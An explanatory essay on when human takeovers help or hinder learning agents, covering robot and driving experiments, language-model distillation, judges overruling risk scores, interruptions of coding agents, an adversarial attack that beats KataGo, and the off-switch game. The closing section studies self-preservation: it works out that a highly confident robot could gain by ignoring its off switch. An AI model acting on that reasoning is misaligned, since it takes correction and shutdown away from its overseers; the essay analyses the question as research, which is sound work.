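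Automatic detectors also make errors. HIL-SERL's were typically more than 95 per cent accurate on test images, but a detector checks many images in each attempt. If it wrongly reported success in 1 per cent of images, and these errors were independent, an attempt of 50 images would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false success. The agent could then learn to produce the images that the detector misclassifies as successes. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples to remove such errors, and SiLRI's continuing corrections serve the same purpose.

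A person's judgement can also limit the agent when success is harder to see than whether a plug is in its socket. If the supervisor in the two-junction problem marked every trip along the short road as a failure, wrongly believing that the road damages the car, the agent would learn to avoid the best route even without any takeovers.

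## Can takeovers hold back an agent that has become better?

A supervisor can keep an agent from learning a better way to do a task by taking over before the agent finishes, even if the task reward is accurate. The reward then measures what happened after the takeover, so the agent gets no evidence of how its own attempt would have ended. If the agent tries the same manoeuvre a hundred times and the supervisor interrupts every time, all hundred results come from the supervisor's way of doing the task.

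### A cautious driver

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The agent tries to overtake, but the supervisor prefers to follow. If the supervisor takes over whenever the agent's action differs from its own, the agent never completes an overtake.

They compare two takeover rules. Under the action rule, the supervisor takes over in situation s if

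average of log π(a | s) < c

where π is the agent's policy, the average is over actions a that the supervisor might take, and c is a threshold. The agent keeps control only if it considers the supervisor's likely actions probable enough. Under the value rule, the supervisor takes over if

V(s) − average of Q(s, a) > ε

Here the average is over the agent's own likely actions, and V and Q are the supervisor's value functions. The tolerance ε is the largest loss the supervisor will accept. If pulling out to overtake looks about as good to the supervisor as staying behind, the agent keeps control.

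The two rules give different guarantees about the return while the agent and the supervisor share control. Leaving out a factor that depends on how often the supervisor takes over, the action rule gives

return(supervisor) − D ≤ return(shared control) ≤ return(supervisor) + D

with D = √2 × R_max × √(H − c) / (1 − γ)². R_max is the largest reward for one step, H is the average entropy of the supervisor's policy (a measure of how much its actions vary), and γ is the discount. The main text of the paper prints the supervisor's return in the middle of this formula, which would make it trivially true. The derivation in the appendix shows that the return under shared control belongs there.

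The value rule gives

return(shared control) ≥ return(supervisor) − ε/(1 − γ)

As with RLIF, this result follows from the performance difference lemma and sets no upper limit on the agent's performance. The action rule does set one, because it keeps the car's behaviour close to the supervisor's.

Neither formula ensures good results. Xue and colleagues used a tolerance of 1.2 and a discount of 0.99 in their driving experiments, so the value rule's guarantee allows a loss of 120 in discounted return. The reward for reaching the destination is only 20, with smaller rewards along the way. The action rule's upper limit applies only to shared control. An agent tested alone could exceed it, but would have to rely on actions it had rarely been allowed to finish.

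An earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), also based takeovers on how much worse an action is, but its aim was to keep training safe. Xue and colleagues add the guarantee about return.

### The price of a higher tolerance

In the two-junction problem, turning left loses 1 in value by the supervisor's values. The value rule therefore blocks an agent that has settled on turning left if the tolerance is below 1, and permits it otherwise.

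| Takeover rule | Left turn at A | Short road at B | Possible returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rule | Blocked | Blocked | 5 |
| Value rule, tolerance below 1 | Blocked | Permitted, but never reached | 5 |
| Value rule, tolerance of 1 or more | Permitted | Permitted | 4, 5 or 10 |

The tolerance that lets the agent find the route worth 10 also lets it take the long road and earn 4. The supervisor can't permit one without the other, because at A they look the same. In a longer task, a tolerance of 1 would permit a loss of 1 at every step, and most of those losses wouldn't lead to anything better.

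An agent that hasn't settled on a choice gets a little more freedom, because the value rule averages over what the agent might do. If it turns left 30 per cent of the time, its average shortfall at A is 0.3, so a tolerance of 0.3 is enough to avoid a takeover. The agent could then discover the short road during training, but the supervisor would take over if it began to turn left more often.

### Supervisors of different quality

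Xue and colleagues turned the value rule into a training method called TS2C ("Teacher-Student Shared Control"). The supervisor is a program that first drives for 50,000 steps, with some random noise, while ten networks learn its action values. It then takes over when the average of the ten estimates indicates that the agent's action would lose too much value, or when the estimates differ too much to be trusted. The agent learns from the task reward by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on the step before each takeover.

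TS2C's agents trained on 100 road scenes in a driving simulator and were tested on 50 others. Their supervisors were three versions of the same program, saved at different stages of its training, so their skill was high, medium or low. The agents reached a similar level within 200,000 steps whichever supervisor they had, and they outperformed the weaker supervisors. EGPO, an earlier method that uses something close to the action rule, did much worse with the medium and low supervisors. TS2C's takeovers became rare soon after the agent started driving, while EGPO's stayed frequent.

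These methods differ in more than their takeover rules, but TS2C performed poorly when Xue and colleagues replaced its value rule with the action rule. This is good evidence that the action rule was holding the agent back. The penalty probably made the problem worse, since the agent learns from it to avoid whatever the supervisor interrupts, including a good overtake.

The action rule did well on one task, balancing a pendulum, where EGPO beat TS2C. Xue and colleagues say this is because the task has only one control, so the supervisor's action was never far from the best one.

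TS2C's supervisors could learn accurate values because they had the simulator's reward and plenty of time to practise. A person would have to judge by eye whether an unfamiliar manoeuvre was worth the risk. The values are also based on the supervisor driving after the manoeuvre starts, so a supervisor who would overtake badly has good reason to stop the agent from trying.

### Takeovers that replace practice

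Takeovers can also slow an agent that is still much worse than its supervisor, because they use up time it could have spent practising. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) found this when they ran HIL-SERL in simulation. The task was to fit a square nut over a peg, and the agent began with 100 demonstrations. The table shows the agent's success rate when it worked alone.

| When the operator took over | Success by about 130,000 steps | Success at 300,000 steps |
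|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| From the start until step 130,000 | 0.08 or less | 0.78 |
| Only after step 150,000 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

The operator tried three styles of early takeover: frequent, in occasional bursts, and in long stretches. None got the agent above 0.08. Over 12 hours of the operator's work, the agent failed all 637 training episodes that had no takeover. The second row of the table shows the agent trained with occasional bursts, which eventually recovered after the takeovers stopped.

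Starting later seemed to help. The agent first reached a success rate of 0.8 after 210,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for the agent without an operator. But the final success rates of 0.94 and 0.90 differ by only two successes in 50 attempts, or about one standard error.

Ankile and colleagues ran each version only once, and for part of the experiment a software fault made the gripper open or close at the wrong moment when the operator took over. The fault can't fully explain the failures, because the long-stretch session ran entirely on corrected software and also ended with no successes. They did not establish why early takeovers were so harmful. One possible cause, which Luo and colleagues had warned about, is that long takeovers ending in success make the agent overestimate how good its situation is. On real robots, HIL-SERL worked very well with takeovers from the start, so the harm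 may depend on the task or on how the operator steps in.

In a harder version of the task, with more varied starting positions, the operator eventually took over in 85 to 96 per cent of episodes. The operator and agent together succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time, but the agent alone succeeded in only 2 per cent of its final tests. An agent trained without an operator almost never succeeded, so the takeovers still helped a little.

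The timing of a takeover within an episode also matters. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated robot that could already open a drawer but had trouble grasping an object in an unfamiliar position. A program took over at a fixed step and finished the task, and the robot then learned to copy it. With the same number of recorded actions, the robot succeeded 42 per cent of the time if the program had taken over immediately and 78 per cent if it had waited until step 80. Much of the data from immediate takeovers showed the drawer being opened, which the robot could already do. But if the program waits too long, the recording may start after the part the robot needs to learn.

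Zhao and colleagues adjust the timing of takeovers automatically. If the supervisor starts by undoing the robot's last movement, their method treats the takeover as too late and makes the next one easier to trigger. If the robot would have done much the same as the supervisor, the method treats the takeover as too early. This makes sense while the supervisor is more skilled than the robot, as in all their experiments. But when the cautious driver steered back into the lane, the method would treat the takeover as too late and make the next one easier to trigger, so the agent would get even less of a chance to overtake.

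### When the supervisor is a language model

In language-model training, both the supervisor and the agent are often programs, so researchers can vary their skill and run many comparisons. In a common method, on-policy distillation, the agent writes its own answers and a stronger model, the supervisor, scores each word or word fragment. The agent learns to match the supervisor's probabilities. *DTDD* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds takeovers to this method. When the two models' predictions differ too much over a stretch of text, the supervisor replaces that stretch and usually finishes the answer. In some tasks it replaces only one action and then returns control.

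They measured how far the agent falls short when it is scored but never taken over:

headroom = 1 − (agent's score / supervisor's score)

Takeovers tended to help when the headroom was above about 10 per cent, and to make little difference or do harm when it was below. Of 23 training runs in 13 settings, 19 fit this pattern. The table gives examples, with the change averaged over training.

| Task | Supervisor's score | Agent's score without takeovers | Change with takeovers, in points |
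|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, agent with little prior training | 35.5 | 22.3 | +4.4 |
| Mathematics, agent already well trained | 58.5 | 54.2 | −0.6 |
| Coding, few takeovers | 68.8 | 51.4 | +2.9 |
| Coding, many takeovers | 68.8 | 51.4 | −7.5 |
| Online shopping | 18.7 | 21.2 | −7.3 |

In the shopping task, the supervisor had trained on a different catalogue and did worse than the agent. By the end, the agent trained with takeovers succeeded 11.6 per cent of the time, less often than either the supervisor or the agent trained without takeovers. A good supervisor can also take over too much. In the coding task, the agent improved when the supervisor wrote about 3 per cent of the training text but got worse when the supervisor wrote about half.

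This describes past runs more than it predicts new ones. He and colleagues chose the 10 per cent boundary after seeing the results, many of the runs share a setting, and measuring the headroom requires first training an agent without takeovers. The gains may also be temporary. On mathematics, takeovers brought the less trained agent to 21.3 per cent after about 70 updates instead of 180, but it finished near 22 per cent with or without them.

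DTDD's takeover rule is also an action rule. It measures how much the two models differ, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check whether the supervisor's continuation is useful. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), takeovers of only four word fragments each raised an agent's accuracy when the supervisor was strong and lowered it when the supervisor was weak. Both effects grew with the number of takeovers.

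A supervisor with a lower overall score than the agent doesn't always harm it, though. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested a supervisor that completed only 2.9 per cent of shopping tasks, mostly because it kept writing replies instead of using the shop's controls. When it took some of the agent's turns during training, one agent still improved from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent, while another slipped from 23.6 to 22.3. Agents finished at similar levels when the same supervisor only scored them. The effect of takeovers depends on how well the supervisor does in the situations where it takes over, which can differ from its average score.

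### Passing the supervisor and falling back

An agent can overtake its supervisor during training and then lose part of the lead. *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in 9 of 11 runs with agents that learned household tasks from a larger model's scores. One agent's success rate rose from 16.5 per cent to a peak of 82.8, then fell to 73.7 by the end of training, still above its supervisor's 68.9.

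Their explanation is that training improves the agent's weak decisions faster than it worsens its strong ones. Suppose a task needs two correct decisions. The supervisor gets each right 83 per cent of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83² = 68.9 per cent of attempts. The agent starts at 99 per cent on one decision and 10 per cent on the other, so it succeeds in 9.9 per cent. If training moves the weak decision towards the supervisor's level 40 times as fast as the strong one, the agent will briefly get the two decisions right about 99 and 83 per cent of the time, and succeed in about 82 per cent of attempts. Further training then lowers its accuracy on the strong decision to 83 per cent as well.

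These supervisors scored the agent's actions without taking control, but training an agent to copy corrections after a takeover also pushes it away from what it does better than the supervisor. Takeovers may do more damage than scoring, because they also cut off attempts that would have succeeded and shown that the agent was right.

Stopping at the peak is only a partial solution, because different skills peak at different times. In the same run, success at tasks that involved examining an object peaked after 15 updates and later fell from 74 to 28 per cent. Success at heating or cooling tasks peaked after 30 updates and stayed there. Zhong and colleagues instead ignore the supervisor's scores for an action if the attempt succeeded and the supervisor considered the action less likely than the agent did. They also keep the probability of such actions from falling too low. The resulting agents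 finished above the best point of ordinary training in all six settings, and up to 20 points above their supervisor. The method needs a signal of whether each attempt succeeded, so it wouldn't work with takeovers alone.

Another way to weaken the supervisor's influence is to treat takeovers as suggestions. In Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues add a small bonus to the task reward for each step under human control, which encourages the agent to try what the person did. A separate set of values, learned without the bonus, predicts what follows each step, so the agent doesn't learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. As takeovers become rarer, so do the bonuses, and the agent learns more from the task reward alone. However, if a supervisor kept interrupting a better agent, the bonuses would continue.

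### When to stop taking over

A supervisor should stop taking over in a given kind of situation once the agent does better there without interruption. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide how much weight a language model should give its supervisor's actions. It compares how well the model would do by taking the supervisor's action and then finishing the task alone with how well it would do by following its own policy throughout.

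In the two-junction problem, an agent that would still take the long road should follow the supervisor and turn right at A. Once the agent has learned to take the short road, following the same advice would leave it 5 worse off.

The number of takeovers is a poor guide to when this happens. In HIL-SERL, takeovers became less frequent as the robot improved, but in DTDD they can become less frequent simply because the agent has become more like its supervisor. If the agent finds a better method that the supervisor doesn't recognize, takeovers may become more frequent just when they should stop. The success rate with takeovers is also a poor guide, as the 95 and 2 per cent figures from the nut-fitting task show.

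Regular tests without takeovers are more informative. Ankile and colleagues run 50 such tests after each round of their own training method, from starting positions the agent hasn't trained on. If the supervisor did the task from the same positions, the results would show who was better overall. They would also show where the agent still needs help. In one of their examples, an agent succeeded 86 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. A supervisor could stop taking over when the agent starts from any of the others.

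Even these tests don't show whether the supervisor was right to interrupt at a particular moment, but in a simulator researchers can return to that moment and try both letting the agent continue and having the supervisor take over. Zhao and Yu identified the moments where an untrained agent differed most from the supervisor, and had the supervisor take over eight times from each. From those moments, the supervisor finished 44 per cent of household tasks and the agent 40 per cent. On science tasks, the supervisor led by nine percentage points. Takeovers were still worthwhile for that agent, and repeating the test during training would show when they stopped being so.

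A real robot can't return to exactly the same moment, but the comparison can still be fair if a coin toss decides whether the supervisor takes over each time they want to. If the agent succeeded in 90 per cent of these cases and the supervisor in 80, it would take about 200 cases with a takeover and 200 without to detect the difference reliably. This is practical for plugging in a cable, where a failed attempt takes a few seconds. For the driver who doesn't want to overtake, letting the agent continue could cause a crash, so the comparison would have to happen in a simulator or on a closed track.

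## Do people who override a better system improve its results?

A supervisor who does a task worse than the agent can still improve its results, as long as enough takeovers come when the agent is about to make a mistake. How many is enough depends on four rates. The agent errs with probability p, and the supervisor errs with probability e when in control. The supervisor takes over in a share s of the agent's errors and, as a false alarm, in a share f of its correct actions. Takeovers help when they remove more errors than they add:

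p × s × (1 − e) > (1 − p) × f × e

For example, a supervisor might err 5 per cent of the time, catch 60 per cent of the agent's errors and interrupt 2 per cent of its correct actions.

| Agent's error rate alone | Error rate with takeovers | Share of takeovers that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.53% | 23% |
| 0.175% | 0.175% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 3% |

In the first row, the supervisor is five times as likely to err as the agent but still nearly halves the agent's error rate. In the last row, the same supervisor raises the error rate of a more accurate agent. The supervisor neither helps nor harms an agent with an error rate of about 0.175 per cent.

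The last column shows why. A takeover replaces the agent's chance of error in that situation with the supervisor's, so this supervisor helps only if more than 5 per cent of takeovers are needed. As the agent improves, it makes fewer errors while false alarms remain as common, so the share of takeovers that are needed falls.

The calculation assumes that e is the same in every case, which is unlikely. Situations where the agent fails may be hard for the supervisor too. If the supervisor fails half the time when correcting real errors, the break-even point rises to about 0.33 per cent. A supervisor who takes over because they have misread a situation will probably act on that misreading, so e may be much higher after a false alarm.

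With only two options, overriding a correct choice always produces a wrong one and overriding a wrong choice always corrects it, so overrides help only if more than half of them replace wrong choices. A supervisor with the same s and f would raise the first agent's error rate from 1 to 2.4 per cent, and would help only an agent that erred more than 3.2 per cent of the time.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

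Bail judges choose between releasing and detaining a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. A points-based algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

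These overrides are hard to judge because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone at or below a given risk score, so their cases showed how often such defendants missed court or were arrested again. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent. This let them estimate how the algorithm would have done by releasing the lowest-risk defendants. They could then compare it with each judge at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge would not look less skilled just for being stricter than the algorithm.

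On average, the defendants judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than those the algorithm would have released. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69 per cent did worse than releasing the same number of people at random, though the second figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

They also compare the judges' decisions with releasing everyone, which doesn't involve the algorithm's ranking. About 15.9 per cent of released defendants missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, the judges detained people who were less risky on average than those they released. The difference is only slightly larger than the standard error, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with the algorithm.

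The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

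Private information can therefore make overrides better or worse, and the number of overrides doesn't show which. Past results are more informative. When the first half of the data predicted that a judge would be one percentage point worse than the algorithm, the judge was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half.

People can sometimes tell when a score is wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied a child maltreatment hotline where a software fault sometimes showed call workers an incorrect risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases, so s was higher than f in the calculation. Overrides can't help in a two-way choice unless s is higher than f, but that isn't enough when the tool is usually right.

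### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In hiring, researchers can observe the rejected option more directly, because an applicant whom a manager passes over is sometimes hired at the same place later. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms spent several weeks training each one. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 25 per cent longer.

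The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while an applicant with a higher one went without a job. They model the manager as choosing workers by

(1 − k) × a + k × b

where a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else the manager likes or wrongly considers important, and k is the strength of that bias. Managers make more exceptions if they have better information about a, and also if k is larger. Only the first reason leads to better hires. If information were the whole explanation, managers who made more exceptions would get better results.

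Managers who overrode the system more often got worse results. Among 445 managers, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. The researchers estimate that workers would stay about 15 per cent longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th).

Nobody assigned exception rates at random, so other differences could explain part of the gap. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would appear to have overruled the test. To reduce these problems, Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. They also compared workers hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants from the same pool who were hired in a later month. Green applicants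 passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red hire, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 per cent longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to establish a difference.

Managers might have been choosing people who would leave sooner but produce more. The firms recorded hourly output for about a quarter of hires, and those figures show no clear benefit from exceptions. But the jobs were simple and the recruiters rarely worked with the people they hired, so a manager's knowledge could be more useful in other settings.

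### People deciding with advice from AI

Laboratory experiments can compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

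| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 |

People usually did better with an AI's help than alone, but when the AI was better than they were, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. When the task was classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 90 per cent.

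A review is either real or fake, so the two-option arithmetic applies. If people had corrected 30 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, they would have gained about 8 points. To finish with 69 per cent accuracy, they must also have changed about 17 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. To match an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time, people have to reject its wrong answers at 2.7 times the rate at which they reject its right ones. For an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio is 99.

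Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, supervisors would tend to judge the AI poorly in the same tasks they do poorly themselves. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, and a supervisor who does a task poorly could still judge the AI well if a good result is easy to recognise.

These figures may be slightly too pessimistic, because picking the better of two measured results after the fact favours the one inflated by chance. They also come from studies published by mid-2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, which is closer to a judge reading a risk score than to a driver taking the wheel from a self-driving car.

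Practice with feedback could also improve the results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision. People and AI together scored +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, compared with the better of the two alone, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the scores were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain these results.

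It is hard to give supervisors feedback on their takeovers, because nobody sees what the agent would have done otherwise. A supervisor could keep making the same needless takeover for years and count each one as a success.

People can improve a system's results without being able to override it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combining the judgements of doctors and AI models gave more accurate results than either group alone. The doctors and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. In these combinations, a doctor's opinion is treated as evidence, so a single mistaken opinion need not overturn a correct diagnosis.

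### Replaying a takeover without the driver

In driving, researchers can try to supply the missing feedback by simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove mostly with a trained operator behind the wheel, and between 2019 and September 2020 they also drove 65,000 miles with nobody there. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the car had stayed in control. The safety record includes every real collision and every collision the simulation predicted.

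This prevents an alert operator from making the car look safer than it is. According to VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months*, the simulations start from what the car and other road users did up to the takeover. Everything after that is a prediction, and Waymo concedes that it can't know exactly what would have happened.

Small errors in the simulation matter a great deal if most takeovers are precautions. Suppose operators take over 10,000 times and prevent 20 collisions. If the simulator wrongly predicts a collision after 0.2 per cent of the other takeovers, it will add about 20 false collisions to the 20 real ones, so about half of the predicted collisions will be false.

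Predicted collisions also measure only the benefit of takeovers, the left side of the break-even formula. To measure the harm, researchers would have to look at collisions that happened after an operator took over and simulate whether the car would have avoided them on its own. For example, an operator who swerves into a cyclist to avoid a car that posed no danger has added an error, even if taking over seemed sensible at the time.

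Waymo's operators were trained to watch the road, but ordinary drivers spend some of their time looking away from it. Zhu and colleagues found in their driving experiments that even people who are watching can be slow to react. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in each second of delay. If half of the needed takeovers came too late to help, the break-even point in the opening example would double to about 0.35 per cent.

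Inattention has a similar effect, and a supervisor has little reason to stay alert when the agent is very reliable. Suppose an inattentive supervisor catches only 20 per cent of the agent's errors but still interrupts 2 per cent of its correct actions. An agent that errs 0.3 per cent of the time on its own would err 0.34 per cent of the time with this supervisor, compared with 0.23 per cent with the attentive one. If the supervisor's false alarms fell by the same proportion as the catches, the break-even point would not change, but the takeovers would do less good.

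### Superhuman on average, beatable in places

All these calculations use average error rates, which can hide situations where the supervisor is far better than the agent. An extreme case is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained to defeat it. The attacking program steers the game towards a position in which KataGo's stones form a closed loop, and KataGo fails to protect them. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million possibilities per move.

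One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. He needed only to know about one kind of position that the programs handled badly, since he could not have outplayed them in general.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding such positions to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks, but another retrained attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May version, even though KataGo was searching 16 times as deeply as in the test of the December version. The extra training seems to have made the attack harder, since the original program lost more often, but it did not remove the weakness.

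A supervisor who knows where an agent is weak can be very useful. Suppose the agent errs 0.05 per cent of the time in ordinary situations and 50 per cent of the time in a rare kind of situation that makes up one case in a thousand. Its average error rate is about 0.1 per cent.

| Who takes over, and when | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.10% |
| The supervisor from the opening example, in any situation | 0.14% |
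| The same supervisor, always and only in the rare situations | 0.055% |

In both of the last two rows, the supervisor has a 5 per cent error rate when acting. The improvement comes entirely from limiting takeovers to situations where the agent's error rate is higher.

But the supervisor has to know which situations those are. In Go, a program found the weakness by playing against KataGo repeatedly, and the human player learned it afterwards. Someone who only watched KataGo win ordinary games might never have noticed it. A Go opponent can also look for weak positions and bring them about, whereas a robot plugging in cables meets situations it handles badly only by accident, unless someone is trying to make it fail.

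### Interrupting AI agents

People who work with software agents have many chances to step in. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with AI coding agents on public projects. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, where a turn is one request and the work that follows it. In another 45.7 per cent, they objected afterwards, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. The programmers had chosen to share their sessions, so they may not be typical.

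More interruptions don't necessarily mean that the agent is doing worse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent interrupted in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same research, attributes the difference to new users approving each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent could account for both changes, so these figures don't show whether the remaining interventions helped.

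People who step in seldom do the work themselves. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who had worked with AI agents to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. Human intervention resolved 76 per cent of the 588 difficulties, and the agents recovered from 23 per cent on their own. The most common help was adding context or clarifying what was wanted (35 per cent) and diagnosing the problem or changing the method (35 per cent). The person took over the work in only 0.7 per cent of cases. These figures come from recollections, and people may overrate how much their help mattered.

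The break-even formula doesn't apply to this kind of help, because the agent still does the work. A person who codes less well than the agent can improve the result by mentioning that a customer uses an old database. The good bail judges also had useful information that the algorithm lacked, but they could use it only by overruling the recommendation. An agent that accepts new information can combine it with its own skill.

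But agents don't always handle interruptions well. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of agents on professional desktop software, two models did best when the user gave specific corrections to finished work, and worse when the user interrupted halfway through and they had to change their plans. Baumann and colleagues also read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that users often stopped the agent before it could produce anything useful. Some of those users may have been right to give up, since the ratings can't show what the agent would have produced if they had let it continue.

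The effect of stepping in also seems to depend on who does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions, using an AI model to rate each user's knowledge of the task. When a session ran into trouble, 4 per cent of novices and 15 per cent of experts still achieved a success that could be verified from the record, such as passing tests. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of these sessions without any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, but experts may still differ from novices in other ways. Expertise here meant knowledge of the subject, such as an accountant knowing which rules a program must enforce. People outside software jobs succeeded almost as often as programmers.

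In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) came closer to a direct test by replaying 89 recorded sessions with new agents and a simulated user. They told one agent to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to, and another to repeat them. The agent that avoided them did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. However, the score rewards needing fewer messages from the user as well as meeting the user's goals. The simulated user was also modeled on the person who had objected, so it would naturally complain more to the agent that repeated those actions. The result shows that the simulated users objected consistently, but it is weaker evidence that their objections led to better software.

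Researchers could compare what a coding agent and a user each do after a takeover, as they can in a simulator. The system would only have to copy the project when the user interrupts and let the agent continue in the copy. Over many interruptions, this would directly measure how often the agent would have been wrong when people stepped in. Researchers can only estimate that rate for court decisions or for cars on public roads.

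## What is human takeover for once the agent is more skilled?

Suppose a robot plugs in cables faster and more reliably than its operator. The operator can no longer improve the robot's technique by taking over. But if the robot is about to plug in a machine that someone has unplugged to repair, the operator can be right to stop it without being skilled at inserting connectors.

A human can take over to correct an error of skill, or to stop an agent from doing something people don't want. Takeovers to correct skill errors become less useful as the agent gets more skilled. But greater skill doesn't ensure that the agent is doing the right thing, and it can let the agent get further with an unwanted goal before anyone notices.

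The break-even calculation for overrides still applies, but its error rates mean something different. The agent's rate now includes mistakes about what people want, which practice at the task may not reduce. The supervisor's rate is now how often they are wrong about what they want, which may be much lower than their error rate at the controls.

### Why an agent might leave its off switch alone

An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist being stopped, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would have a reason to cooperate instead. In their game, a robot is trying to do what is best for a human but isn't sure how good its planned action would be. It has three options:

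- It can act straight away, which is worth U to the human.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.
- It can switch itself off, for 0.

The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the robot's best alternative.

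If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Being stopped doesn't conflict with the robot's objective, because the human only stops actions that the robot would avoid if it knew their true value.

A small example shows what happens when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10.

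| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act straight away | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

A robot that is 80 per cent confident that its action is right gains 1 by waiting for the fallible human. At 99 per cent confidence it loses 0.9 by waiting, so it would do better to ignore the off switch. When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong. A more capable agent will usually expect to be wrong less often than the human.

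Higher stakes give the robot more reason to wait. If a bad action were worth −500, a robot with 99 per cent confidence would expect 4.9 from acting and 8.4 from waiting for the same human. Waiting would be better as long as the human erred less than about a third of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

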